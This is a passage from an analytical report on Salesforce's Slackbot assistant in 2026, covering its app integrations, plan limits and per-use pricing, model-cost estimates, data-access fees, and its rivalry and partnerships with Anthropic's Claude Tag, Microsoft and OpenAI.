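
Tomas's approval is most useful when he knows something that isn't recorded in the programs. If Brightwater's finance director left last month and nobody updated the record, Slackbot will address the contract to the wrong person, and every step will still appear to have worked. The order of the steps matters too. If Tomas also asked Slackbot to mark the deal as "contract sent", it should do so only after Docusign confirms that the contract went out, because a failure at Docusign would otherwise leave a false entry in Salesforce. In Slack's own version of this example, from March, Slackbot updates the deal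 last.

### The release in June and what it connected

Slack told developers about the MCP client on 18 June and made it generally available on 24 June. At the March announcement, Salesforce had said the client could reach "any tool", including more than 2,600 apps in Slack's marketplace and more than 6,000 in Salesforce's. But Slackbot can use an app through MCP only if somebody has built a server for it, and the client launched with a little over 20 partner apps.

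Some of those were not ready either. Slack named Notion, a notes and documents program, as a launch partner, but further down in the same announcement marked it "coming soon", along with PagerDuty, Adobe and Tableau Next, Salesforce's program for charts and data analysis. Slack listed Box, Canva, Docusign, Figma, Linear and Zoom, among others, as available. A company that uses several of these may find 20 apps enough.

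Companies can also connect their own servers, for example for an internal database. Slack says this takes minutes, which is plausible if the server already exists. When an administrator installs an app with a server, everyone who has Slackbot can use it, though each person may still need an account with the program. Because developers can add tools to a server later, Slack introduced settings in August that let administrators control individual tools and choose a default for new ones.

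Salesforce's own products were slower to appear than its partners'. In a July newsletter, Slack (2026) told developers they could connect any MCP server to Slackbot, including Salesforce's. But as late as October, Slack wrote on its product page that Slackbot would "soon" work across Agentforce, Tableau, Salesforce data and MuleSoft, which Salesforce sells for connecting business systems. Slackbot had been able to change Salesforce records since May, so "Salesforce data" presumably meant something wider. MuleSoft's place on the list is harder to explain, because Slack had listed it as available when it released the client. A customer who needs one of these connections should ask to see it working.

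There is little evidence of how well any of this works in daily use. Slack's developers ran a live demonstration in which Slackbot sorted support tickets during a simulated outage. Salesforce also quoted Sia Ghazvinian, co-founder of the small company abivo.ai, who tells Slackbot what happened on a customer call and lets it update the records. This is an example of real use, but Salesforce selected the customer. Among the same quotations, the head of Docusign used the future tense to discuss contracts in Slack. Slack does not appear to have published how often Slackbot completes requests involving two or more programs, or how often users reject the actions it proposes.

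### From a private panel to the channel

At launch, Slackbot could produce only text. On 29 July, Slack added the ability to generate images and to make PowerPoint or Google Slides presentations from a company's templates. Slackbot can also now write and run Python code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the code away from other systems (Slack, 2026). This helps it answer questions that involve numbers, because a language model may make mistakes when it adds up a long column by itself, while a correctly written program will get the total right.

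The same release introduced "surfaces", which are dashboards, reports, polls and calculators that Slackbot builds and a team can pin to a channel. The July release did not include video, which reporters had asked about in January.

At Dreamforce in September, Slack presented a Slackbot that joins channels, and by October it was inviting teams on its product page to tag Slackbot into a discussion. After an outage, for example, engineers could ask it to read a long thread and list the cause, the fix and the next steps.

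Colleagues can correct an answer that Slackbot gives in a channel. If Lena had asked about the marketing budget in a channel that Helen also read, Helen could have pointed out that the $400,000 figure was out of date. In Slackbot's private panel, nobody else would have seen the mistake. But answering in a channel can also expose information that some people there shouldn't see.

### Who could use it

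In October, Free and Pro users still had only the trial that began in April, which Slack called "a limited sample". Business+ users had a weekly message limit, and Enterprise+ users had unlimited access.

In March, Salesforce said that all new Salesforce customers would receive Slack that summer, "AI-powered" from the first day. The offer that Slack released on 29 May covered only new customers on the Enterprise and Unlimited editions of Salesforce. They got a workspace on Slack's Free plan, so they had the trial version of Slackbot unless they paid for more.

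In September, Slack put Slackbot inside Lightning, Salesforce's main interface, so people who work mainly in Salesforce can use it without opening Slack. A sales manager looking at a list of deals, for example, can ask which ones have had no recent activity. The Business+ and Enterprise+ plans include this, and other customers pay for it with credits.

### The January promise about other agents

In January Salesforce said that Slackbot would "soon" choose the right agent for a request and direct it, and in March Slack described it as already doing this. In one example, a support representative has a complaint about both billing and shipping, and Slackbot passes it to the right Agentforce agent. In another, an engineer asks for an urgent fix, and Slackbot has Vercel's agent deploy the new code and Linear's agent update the issue.

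In its April roadmap, Slack planned to connect Slackbot to Agentforce agents and other companies' agents by June, and to have several agents work together on a complex task later in the year. Salesforce now advertises that Slackbot can bring in outside agents such as ChatGPT and Gemini. But in October a product page still listed Agentforce, the product Salesforce had bet on most heavily, as coming "soon". The page may have been out of date, but Slack's release notes from August to November don't mention an Agentforce connection either.

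MCP has fulfilled part of the promise in a different way, by letting an employee describe a task and leave Slackbot to find the right program, which may have its own agent behind the tool. But managing several agents is much harder than picking one tool from a list. In the complaint about billing and shipping, the customer should get a refund if the parcel is lost but perhaps not if it is a day late. Slackbot would have to wait for the shipping agent's answer, assess whether it is reliable, and then tell the billing agent what to do.

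In October Slack released a more modest way to combine agents. Its Workflow Builder can now start a conversation with Slackbot or another agent as a step in a workflow. For example, an IT team can have a workflow post basic advice about a broken connection, with a button people can click to send the question to a helpdesk agent if the advice doesn't work. This is probably more dependable than letting Slackbot choose the agent, but whoever builds the workflow has to pick the agent and write the prompt.

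## Prices, model costs and charges for access to data

Slackbot cost nothing extra on Business+ and Enterprise+ at launch, but Slack had raised the price of Business+ in June 2025. The price rose from $12.50 to $15 per user per month for customers who pay annually, an increase that Slack attributed to "new advanced AI capabilities" and closer links with Salesforce. For customers who pay monthly, it rose from $15 to $18, according to TechSpot's *Salesforce hikes Slack prices, adds AI tools for all paid users*.

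Companies that had been buying the Slack AI add-on now paid less, because Business+ and the $10 add-on had together cost $22.50. Companies that didn't want AI paid 20% more for a plan that included it.

### What each plan includes

The Business+ price has not changed since launch. The table combines Slack's own price page with Salesforce's *Slack Pricing* and Slack's current limits.

| Plan | Per user per month, paid annually | Paid monthly | Slackbot |
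|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | A fixed number of trial messages |
| Pro | $7.25 | $8.75 | A fixed number of trial messages |
| Business+ | $15 | $18 | 15 messages a week |
| Enterprise+ | By quotation | By quotation | No message limit |

Softcat's *Detailed Pricing* (2025), a British reseller's price list for the public sector, gives some idea of what Enterprise+, the top plan, might cost. It lists Business+ at £116.71 per user per year and Enterprise Grid, an older plan for large organisations, at £299.25. If Enterprise+ has a similar markup to Enterprise Grid, it costs about two and a half times as much as Business+, though large customers usually negotiate.

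Microsoft's prices are hard to compare with these because they cover much more software. Blake (2026), in the trade-site article *Enterprise AI Costs Hundreds Per Seat at Microsoft Slack*, estimated that Microsoft 365 with Copilot costs $69 to $90 per user per month on the common E3 and E5 plans, and up to $99 on the newer E7. Those prices include Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. When Microsoft released Copilot to businesses in 2023, it charged $30 a month on top of the Office subscription. Google took the same approach as Slack. In January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as an add-on, included it in Workspace plans and raised the price of Business Standard from $12 to $14. The $30 and $14 prices may have changed since.

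A company that already pays for Slack and Microsoft 365 should compare what each assistant would add to its bill. Slackbot adds nothing on the Business+ plan, but each employee gets only 15 messages a week. Follow-ups count toward that limit, so Amy Bauer's launch demonstration, with its five requests and the question about animals, would have used six messages. An employee who runs out on Wednesday has to wait until the allowance resets on Monday.

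Salesforce's launch announcement does not mention the limit, but it was in place by April, when Slack (2026) offered Pro teams a temporary exemption if they upgraded to Business+. Slack also limits tasks that run automatically, at first to three a day and now to fifteen.

Techzine's *Salesforce will adjust Slackbot limit for Business subscription* called the message limit far too low, since many users on Enterprise plans reported as many as ten conversations a day. It also argued that Slack shouldn't count messages, because a question that takes one quick search uses as much of the allowance as a job that reads from several programs and runs for minutes. That seems right, and the limit also encourages people to put several requests into one long message, which saves Slack little and makes the answer harder to check.

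### Charging by use

At Salesforce's developer conference, Parker Harris agreed that Slack needed to revisit the limit, which he called a first attempt. According to Techzine, he said that Slack did not offer usage-based pricing and did not want to, but could not afford unlimited use at the Business+ price.

Slack does sell extra use, however, through Flex Credits, the prepaid units that Salesforce introduced for Agentforce. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* gave the price in 2025 as $500 for 100,000 credits, or half a cent each. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists two rates for Slackbot:

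- A Standard action, such as a search, a calendar change or a call to another company's program, uses 40 credits, or 20 cents.
- An Advanced action, such as deep research or building a dashboard, uses 200 credits, or $1.

An ordinary Agentforce action uses 20 credits, half the Standard Slackbot rate. A single request can involve several actions. When Tomas, the sales representative in the earlier example, asked Slackbot to update a deal and send a contract, Slackbot had to read a Salesforce record, change it and call Docusign. If each of these three steps counted as one Standard action, the request would cost 60 cents.

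Many Business+ customers can't buy credits because Slack requires a connected Salesforce system on the Enterprise or Unlimited edition. Administrators of both products also have to approve the spending. A company that uses Slack without Salesforce can either accept the weekly limit or move to Enterprise+.

In mid-2026 Salesforce made the fixed price a selling point. Its *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter* offers "tokenless" AI at a fixed cost per person, so that staff can work without thinking about the cost of each request. "Tokenless" means that Salesforce pays for the tokens, which Slackbot uses on every plan. Despite the title, the offer applies only to Enterprise+.

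The fixed price may not always cover every feature. In an earlier version of its help page, Slack warned that it might charge by use for advanced features released after June 2026, with 30 days' notice. In the current version, Slack says only that it may add limits on Advanced actions. A company signing a long contract for Enterprise+ should get any charges and limits for those features in writing.

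Salesforce has been moving towards charging by use for other products. Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce acquires m3ter to add consumption-based billing to Agentforce* that Salesforce agreed in June to buy m3ter, a London firm whose software measures customers' use and calculates their bills, to add this kind of pricing to Agentforce. Salesforce also sets monthly token budgets by role for its own staff in sales, customer success and services, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). Those budgets presumably cover more than Slackbot, but they show that Salesforce considers its employees' use of AI expensive enough to measure.

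### What a heavy user might cost

With a flat price, Salesforce receives the same amount whether an employee never opens Slackbot or uses it all day, but its model costs rise with every request. Rob Seaman told VentureBeat in March that Slack's engineers had worked closely with Anthropic to put the right amount of text into the context window without "making fiscally irresponsible decisions for ourselves".

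Salesforce's actual rates and its customers' usage are not public, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose an employee makes 20 requests a day on 20 working days a month. For each request, the model reads 30,000 tokens of instructions, messages and files, perhaps 22,000 words, and writes 800 tokens. Over the month it reads 12 million tokens and writes 320,000.

In spring 2026 Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.7 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026). The calculation is:

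- Reading: 12 × $5 = $60
- Writing: 0.32 × $25 = $8
- Total: $68 a month, or 17 cents per request

That is more than four times the price of Business+ with annual billing, and it excludes Slack's other costs. Nearly all of it is the cost of processing the model's input, so Seaman's team concentrated on what goes into the context window.

Salesforce has two obvious ways to reduce the cost. One is caching, in which the provider stores text that the model reads repeatedly, such as the standing instructions and the list of tools. Anthropic has charged about a tenth of its normal price to read cached text. Search results differ with each question, so the table counts only half the text as cached. It also leaves out the small charge for storing that text.

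The other way is to use a cheaper model. At its release, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, a fifth of the Opus price.

| How Slackbot handles the 400 requests | Model cost per month |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, no caching | $68.00 |
| Opus 4.7, half the text cached | $41.00 |
| Haiku 4.5, no caching | $13.60 |
| Haiku 4.5, half the text cached | $8.20 |
| A quarter to Opus and the rest to Haiku, half the text cached | $16.40 |

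Marc Benioff has argued for the arrangement in the bottom row. The Next Web reported that he wants an "intermediary layer" that sends hard requests to a model like Claude and easy ones to a smaller one. But it is hard to tell which requests are easy. Lena's question about the marketing budget looked like a simple lookup but needed a second search. Haiku 4.5 also did far worse than Anthropic's Opus models in SlackBench, so careless routing could save money mainly by giving worse answers.

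The example's total could also be too low because it leaves out the model's reasoning, which Anthropic charges for at the same rate as the written answer. If Opus 4.7 produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning for each request, the uncached total would rise by $30 to $98.

These numbers make the Business+ limit of 15 messages a week easier to understand. That is 65 messages a month, which would cost about $11 at 17 cents each and leave $4 of the $15 subscription for running the rest of Slack. If half the text is cached, the cost falls to under $7.

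Enterprise+ has no such limit, so whether its flat price covers the cost depends on average use. If one of ten employees makes 400 requests a month and the others make 20 each, the group costs $98.60 a month at 17 cents a request. That is about $10 per person, which a flat price can easily cover. If the other nine come to use Slackbot as much as their colleague does, the cost rises to $680 while the subscription revenue stays the same. Salesforce is working hard to increase use in this way. It is betting that models will become cheaper faster than employees find new uses for them, or that customers who depend on Slackbot will accept a higher price at renewal.

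### Paying to reach the data from elsewhere

A company can avoid Slackbot's limits by using another assistant, but that assistant still needs access to Slack and Salesforce data. Salesforce has made that access more restricted and, in some cases, more expensive.

In May 2025 Slack changed the terms for its API, through which other companies' software reads Slack data. Those companies could no longer copy messages in bulk or keep them in a long-term index, and had to search Slack live instead. This was a serious problem for Glean and similar products, which build one index across all of a customer's programs so that they can rank a Slack message against an email or a document. Without Slack messages in that index, they have to rely on the results of Slack's own search.

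There is a reasonable security argument for the change. Every copy of a company's messages is another place they can leak from, and a copy may keep messages that the company has since deleted. Slack follows the same rule when it searches Google Drive. But the messages belong to the customer, who might reasonably accept that risk for a better search. Security also doesn't explain why, in September 2026, outside agents still lacked the more thorough search that Slackbot used.

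Salesforce raised its charges for software companies whose products connect to customer records in Salesforce, and those companies may pass the increase on to their own customers. Fivetran sells software that copies business data from one system to another. Its chief executive, George Fraser, warned that customers might be unable to use Fivetran to copy their records into Snowflake, a separate database service, and have to use Salesforce's Data Cloud instead. He warned that they might also be unable to work with their data through ChatGPT and have to use Agentforce. Salesforce described the new pricing as standard industry practice, according to *Salesforce rolls out new Slackbot AI agent*.

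Fraser has a commercial interest, since the fees affect Fivetran's business. But Salesforce's reply doesn't really answer the objection, because a charge can be common in the industry and still push customers towards the seller's own products. Salesforce could easily defend a fee that covered only the cost of running the API, but not one high enough to make Fivetran uncompetitive.

The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside AI agents, as a step towards charging for their use as well. Salesforce's August rate card already lists a "Headless Platform Interaction", in which software uses Salesforce without going through its screens. The price is "TBA", and the charge will be added to any others that apply.

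Customers who work from Claude may therefore pay twice. When Salesforce and Anthropic announced closer links between their products in August, Salesforce finance executive Mike Spencer said both companies would charge for use when a customer accessed Salesforce data from Claude. 杨 reported in *Salesforce大涨！“软件末日”终结？* that Spencer also expected the links to lead customers to buy more expensive Salesforce subscriptions. By contrast, Slackbot's calls to Salesforce's own MCP tools "aren't metered", according to Slack's help page. Until Salesforce sets the missing price, customers can't work out how much cheaper Slackbot will be than an outside agent for the same task.

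### Money between Salesforce and Anthropic

Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic as well as a customer. It has invested more than $300 million in the company since early 2023, according to The Next Web, which estimated its stake at about 1% when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion. That made the stake worth roughly $3.8 billion. Benioff has said that Salesforce turned to Anthropic after Microsoft blocked it from investing in OpenAI.

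Benioff said on the *All-In* podcast that Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026. This forecast of one year's purchases is separate from the total invested over several years. Neither company had confirmed the forecast in official disclosures when The Next Web reported it.

Almost all of the $300 million was for coding, not for running Slackbot. If each of Slackbot's million active users behaved like the employee in the example, their tokens would cost $816 million a year at list price. This is well over twice Benioff's forecast for the whole company, and more than a quarter of the $3 billion in revenue that Slack expected for the year. Most users probably make far fewer requests, and Salesforce probably pays less than list price. Some of the cost may go to Amazon, which hosts the models for Slack, and so fall outside Benioff's figure.

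Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made Salesforce's investment look much better. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. A 1% stake would have been worth $17.5 billion, although Salesforce's stake has probably shrunk as Anthropic issued new stock.

Salesforce's stake in Anthropic gives it little protection against higher model prices. If Anthropic charged Salesforce an extra $100 million, a 1% owner's share would be $1 million at most. Salesforce also cannot use its shares to keep prices down. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a trust elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost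 everything else. Salesforce has more bargaining power as a large customer that can move some of Slackbot's work to Gemini.

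## Anthropic as supplier, competitor and partner

Anthropic supplies the model behind Slackbot, but during 2026 it also gave people two ways to use Slack and Salesforce data without Slackbot. They could work from Claude itself or tag Anthropic's own assistant in a Slack channel.

Claude could already search Slack, and on 26 January, 13 days after Slackbot's release, it gained the ability to draft and post messages there. The AI Economy reported that a user could, for example, ask for a message summing up an incident, edit the draft inside Claude and click a button to post it to the right channel. Salesforce connected Claude to Agentforce at the same time, so Claude could use an Agentforce agent to carry out work in Salesforce.

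Slackbot could already do some of this. The AI Economy explained the overlap by arguing that Salesforce doesn't need to own the interface people work in, as long as the work runs through its systems. Salesforce relied on the same argument in its later deals with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Claude Tag

On 23 June Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, to replace its earlier Slack app. Anyone in a channel can type @Claude with a request, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Claude divides the job into stages, works through them and posts the result in the thread.

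In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, two engineers notice that a checkout page has been slow all morning. One of them tags Claude, which compares response times before and after that day's software update, reproduces the slow database query and starts preparing a fix. It posts a checklist as it works, so anyone in the channel can follow its progress or redirect it.

Slackbot gained memory and an MCP client one day after Claude Tag came out, so the table compares the two assistants as of 24 June.

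| | Slackbot | Claude Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Where people used it | A private panel | Shared channels and direct messages |
| What it could reach | What the person asking could open | What an administrator had connected to the channel |
| Memory | One person's work | One channel's work |
| Work without a new request | Tasks a user had scheduled | Also updates and follow-ups of its own, if an administrator allowed them |
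| Price | Part of the Slack plan | Charged by use, on top of a Claude plan |
| Who sold and ran it | Salesforce | Anthropic |

The difference in access matters most in a channel like Marta's, where most of the 30 members can't see customer discounts in Salesforce. Slackbot uses the permissions of whoever is asking. Claude Tag has its own identity in each channel, so its answers depend on what the administrator has connected to that channel. If the administrator gives that identity broad access to Salesforce, even the most junior member could look up a customer's discount. If the administrator leaves Salesforce disconnected, even Marta can't look it up through the channel's own setup. An IT department can check a few channel settings more easily than thousands of individual permissions, but one wrong setting exposes data to everyone in the channel.

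Members can also let Claude use their personal connections for their own requests in a channel. If Marta does this, she could again bring up information that her colleagues aren't supposed to see.

Claude Tag's clearest advantage over Slackbot was shared memory. If an engineer explained on Monday how the team tested its software, a colleague who tagged Claude on Thursday didn't have to explain it again. Slackbot's memory would have helped only the first engineer. Cat Wu, who leads product work on Claude Code and on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, called both older products "very single-player" in an interview for *Anthropic launches Claude Tag* (Nolan, 2026).

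However, Claude Tag can remember a channel only if Anthropic stores information about it. Anthropic does not offer Claude Tag to organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it keeps nothing after answering a request. It also excludes organisations that manage their own encryption keys or use its setup for health data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

The two products are also billed differently. By default, anyone in the Slack workspace can tag Claude in a channel without a Claude seat, and the organisation pays for the work from a balance with a spending limit. A direct message normally counts against the sender's own Claude seat. For a company that already has Slackbot, Claude Tag has to be good enough to justify a second bill. Anthropic's *Claude Tag launch promo for Claude Team and Enterprise* covered that cost for some companies at first, with credits that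 lasted until 1 September.

Anthropic cited its own staff's work as evidence that Claude Tag is useful, saying that an internal version created 65% of its product team's code. Nolan attributed a different claim to Wu, that Claude Tag was approving and incorporating 65% of the team's code changes. To judge how much human checking remains, a customer would need to know whether the figure describes writing code or approving it. Anthropic's product team is also an unusually favourable test, since it builds the tool and can fix problems it runs into.

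### What worried Salesforce's employees

The Information reported that week, under a headline about "Anthropic's Invasion of Slack", that some Salesforce employees were confused about why the company had promoted Claude Tag on social media. Slack already had an assistant, Slackbot, which also ran on Anthropic's models.

The Next Web's *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* gives a fuller account of that reporting, in which some employees saw Claude Tag as a threat to Agentforce as well as to Slackbot. If a support team can hand its work to Claude in a channel, it has less reason to pay Salesforce for a specialised agent. Semjonova's *Claude Tag Raises a Bigger Question* (2026) reports that some employees thought the difference between Slackbot and Claude Tag was tiny. None of these accounts gives the number of employees who felt this way, so they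 don't show how common the worry was.

The worry is reasonable because Claude Tag changes Anthropic's position with Slack's customers. When someone uses Slackbot, Anthropic doesn't deal with the customer or receive the question. With Claude Tag, the customer signs up with Anthropic, pays Anthropic and uses Anthropic's settings to decide what Claude may do. A team's accumulated memories also stay with Anthropic, which would make it harder to go back to Slackbot after a year. The Next Web wrote in the same article that data sent to Claude never leaves Salesforce's systems, but that describes Claude inside Salesforce's own products, whereas Claude Tag runs only on Anthropic's service.

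Customers were puzzled too. Gaurav Kheterpal, a member of a Salesforce advisory board, wrote on LinkedIn about being excited by Claude Tag but confused about how it fitted with Slackbot. When Semjonova asked Salesforce's public help agent, an AI system, it described Agentforce, Slackbot and Claude Tag as "integrated layers" and said users should start with Slackbot and tag Claude if they needed "advanced AI". Semjonova pointed out that this doesn't explain much, since Slackbot also uses advanced AI.

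Slack's own distinction made more sense. According to Engadget's *Anthropic partnered with Slack to add Claude as your new teammate* (2026), Slack considered Slackbot a deeply integrated but more traditional assistant, and Claude Tag a teammate people could delegate work to. Engadget later edited the article to clarify this difference and that the two companies had worked together on the release.

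The distinction was already imperfect in June, since people could message Claude Tag privately. It weakened further when Slack let teams tag Slackbot in channels and added tasks that Slackbot starts after an event. An employee can now reasonably ask either assistant to read a long thread and list what remains to be done.

There is little evidence so far that Claude Tag has taken users from Slackbot. Slackbot's active users more than doubled in the quarter Salesforce reported in August. But Claude Tag was available, in beta, for only the last few weeks of that quarter, and Slackbot could have grown faster without it.

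### Salesforce's case for an open Slack

Long before June, Salesforce had argued that customers would switch between programs less often if they could use every company's agents in Slack. A company whose staff work with Claude in Slack has another reason to keep paying for Slack. Their threads with Claude also become part of Slack's archive, which Slackbot can search later.

Blocking Claude Tag would have been risky. In *Anthropic攻入微软腹地*, an article about Anthropic's plans to enter Microsoft Teams, 董 argued that customers who wanted Claude Tag might move to whichever platform allowed it. That seems right, especially since Anthropic was already a popular supplier. Nolan cited spending data from the payments company Ramp in which 34.4% of US firms were paying Anthropic in May, slightly more than were paying OpenAI.

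This argument is much stronger for Slack than for Slackbot. Slack can benefit from a busy channel even if Claude Tag, rather than Slackbot, does the work there. The benefit to Slack lasts only while people need Slack to use Claude Tag. At the June launch, The Next Web reported that Anthropic planned to bring the product to Microsoft Teams and email within weeks. On 1 July, 董 repeated a report by The Information that the Teams version was coming soon. But in mid-November, Anthropic's product page still described Claude Tag as a public beta that works in Slack, so Slack kept its advantage for longer than those reports suggested.

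Salesforce's second argument, which doesn't depend on Slack, is that the company can let people use any assistant because it keeps the customer data, the permissions and the business rules. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, said in an interview for *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026), "The value of Salesforce is not in our UI [user interface] itself." He said the value lies in the data and in the working practices that companies have built into Salesforce over many years.

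### Claudeforce

Stokes was explaining Claudeforce, the expanded partnership that Salesforce and Anthropic announced on 26 August. Its first product, Salesforce in Claude, is a plugin that runs in Cowork. It gives Claude access to a sales team's records and adds 37 skills for tasks such as preparing for meetings and reviewing deals.

The idea for the plugin came partly from Anthropic's sales staff. Customers had been connecting Claude to Salesforce themselves, but each user had to set up the connection and make sure it respected their permissions. According to Stokes, when Salesforce raised the problem, Anthropic replied that its staff already used Salesforce almost entirely through Claude, with skills they had written. The two companies turned that setup into the plugin, which an administrator connects once for everyone.

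Suppose Tomas, the sales representative with the Brightwater renewal, works in Claude instead of Slack. He asks it to lower the deal from $48,000 to $45,000. Claude looks for a skill that covers changes to deals and reads its instructions. After he approves the change, Claude sends it to Salesforce using his permissions. If his company requires a manager to approve discounts above 5%, Salesforce should apply that rule to this one, which is 6.25%. The rule would also apply if he used Slackbot, so Salesforce doesn't need to worry much about which assistant he chooses.

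Stokes said that deciding which deals to work on used to take a seller "like 10,000 clicks", and that Claude could do it in about 30 seconds. The click count is an exaggeration, but reading through dozens of records every morning is slow, and Claude can do it much faster. Claude can also misjudge a deal, and a seller who no longer opens the records is less likely to notice.

The announcement on 26 August covered only selected pilot customers. Anthropic released the plugin in beta on 15 September, according to its *Salesforce in Claude*, and neither company appears to have announced a general release by early December. Customers need separate contracts with Salesforce and Anthropic. They should also check which model they plan to use, because Salesforce's product page, *Claudeforce* (2026), promised zero data retention for Anthropic's Sonnet, Opus and Haiku models but didn't mention Fable,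 Anthropic's most capable model on general sale.

Claudeforce supports Stokes's argument in the short term. A company can't easily move twenty years of records and approval rules to a Salesforce competitor, and it still needs them when its sellers use Claude. The longer-term risk for Salesforce is that sellers who never see its screens may have no opinion about which CRM system holds the data. If a competitor offers to hold the same records and rules for less, the sellers' managers will face fewer complaints about switching, though the technical work of moving everything would remain.

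### The same offer to Microsoft and OpenAI

Anthropic did not get this access exclusively. On 17 November Microsoft and Salesforce announced Copilotforce, which brings Salesforce data into Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft released part of it, a plugin with at least 38 sales skills, as a public preview that day, according to overfeed.news' *Microsoft and Salesforce Launch Copilotforce, Tie Customer Data into Microsoft AI* (2026). A version of Salesforce's sales software inside Teams was available only to pilot customers.

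Marc Benioff was mocking Copilot as "Clippy 2.0" as recently as February. Accenture, the consulting firm that is helping to design Copilotforce and trying it first, illustrates why Salesforce would sell through Copilot anyway. Accenture has given Copilot to more than 740,000 people but has 55,000 Salesforce users. Most of the others probably don't need a CRM system every day, but some might occasionally want to ask about a customer, and they already have Copilot open.

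The division of responsibility resembles the one in Claudeforce. 葉 (2026) reports in *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料* that Salesforce controls access to customer data and applies the business rules, while Microsoft applies its usual controls to messages and documents. A user has to confirm any change before Copilot writes it to Salesforce.

Microsoft also sells a competing CRM, Dynamics 365, and introduced a version of it inside Copilot on the same day (Teper, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). A company can therefore use either Salesforce or Dynamics 365 from Copilot. This will be a good test of Stokes's claim about where Salesforce's value lies, because customers will no longer have much reason to prefer Salesforce for its familiar screens.

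On 2 December Salesforce (2026) announced a third arrangement, ChatGPTforce, with OpenAI. Sellers can update records by talking to ChatGPT, which can also draw on Slack conversations when it prepares a price quote. The deal affects Slackbot more directly than Copilotforce does, because it includes OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Employees can message a dot in Slack, add it to a channel and give it work. A dot might watch a seller's main accounts, notice a serious support problem just before a customer meeting and send an updated briefing. Dots do what Claude Tag does in Slack, so Anthropic now has to compete with OpenAI for the same channels.

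Three deals in just over three months suggest that Salesforce wants every large AI company to depend on its data, without any of them becoming the only way to access that data. This is probably Salesforce's best protection, because Anthropic could demand better terms if it had exclusive access. Because Copilot and ChatGPT offer similar sales skills, a customer unhappy with Claude can switch assistants and keep Salesforce.

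### Whether Slackbot still depends on Claude

Salesforce has been slower to bring that kind of choice to Slackbot. In January Parker Harris said Slack would support other models during the year and use Google's Gemini for some things. In August Salesforce (2026) called Claude "the default model for Slack" and said it powered Slackbot by default. In October Salesforce still described Slackbot on its product page as "powered by Claude".

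"Default" leaves room for other models, but there appears to be no public evidence that Gemini or any other outside model has taken over part of Slackbot's language work. Claude has mainly been a model for text and code, so another model may be generating the images Slackbot has offered since July. Salesforce doesn't appear to have said which one.

Salesforce advertises the ability to hand a Slackbot request to ChatGPT or Gemini, but Claude would still choose Slackbot's searches and write its ordinary answers, so this is not the change Harris described. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the December announcement that OpenAI was excited "to bring our models to more Salesforce products", but he did not name Slackbot.

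Salesforce could still carry out the January plan, but switching gets harder as people rely on Slackbot more. In August it estimated that Slackbot was saving its own staff 8.1 million hours a year, or about 156,000 a week. That is more than twice the estimate from May and somewhat above February's, though Salesforce again didn't explain how it measured the hours. Customers have also written skills and scheduled tasks that they tested with Claude. A different model might follow the same instructions differently, for example by leaving out a section of a weekly report, and Slack would have to find such problems before its customers did.

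Salesforce's dependence on Anthropic is more uncomfortable because Anthropic also sells a competing product, Claude Tag. Anthropic decides when to release a new model and what to charge for it, and it can design Claude Tag around that model before Salesforce has finished testing it for Slackbot. Claude Tag launched on Opus 4.8, but Slack has never said which version of Claude Slackbot uses, so customers can't tell whether Claude Tag has the better model. No published account suggests that Anthropic has held anything back from Salesforce.

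Salesforce has power over Anthropic too. Claude Tag needs Slack's permission to read channels, and Slack cut off Glean in 2025, showing that it was willing to change the rules for competitors. If Slack opened its most thorough search to Claude Tag, Slackbot would lose one of the few advantages that Anthropic can't easily copy.
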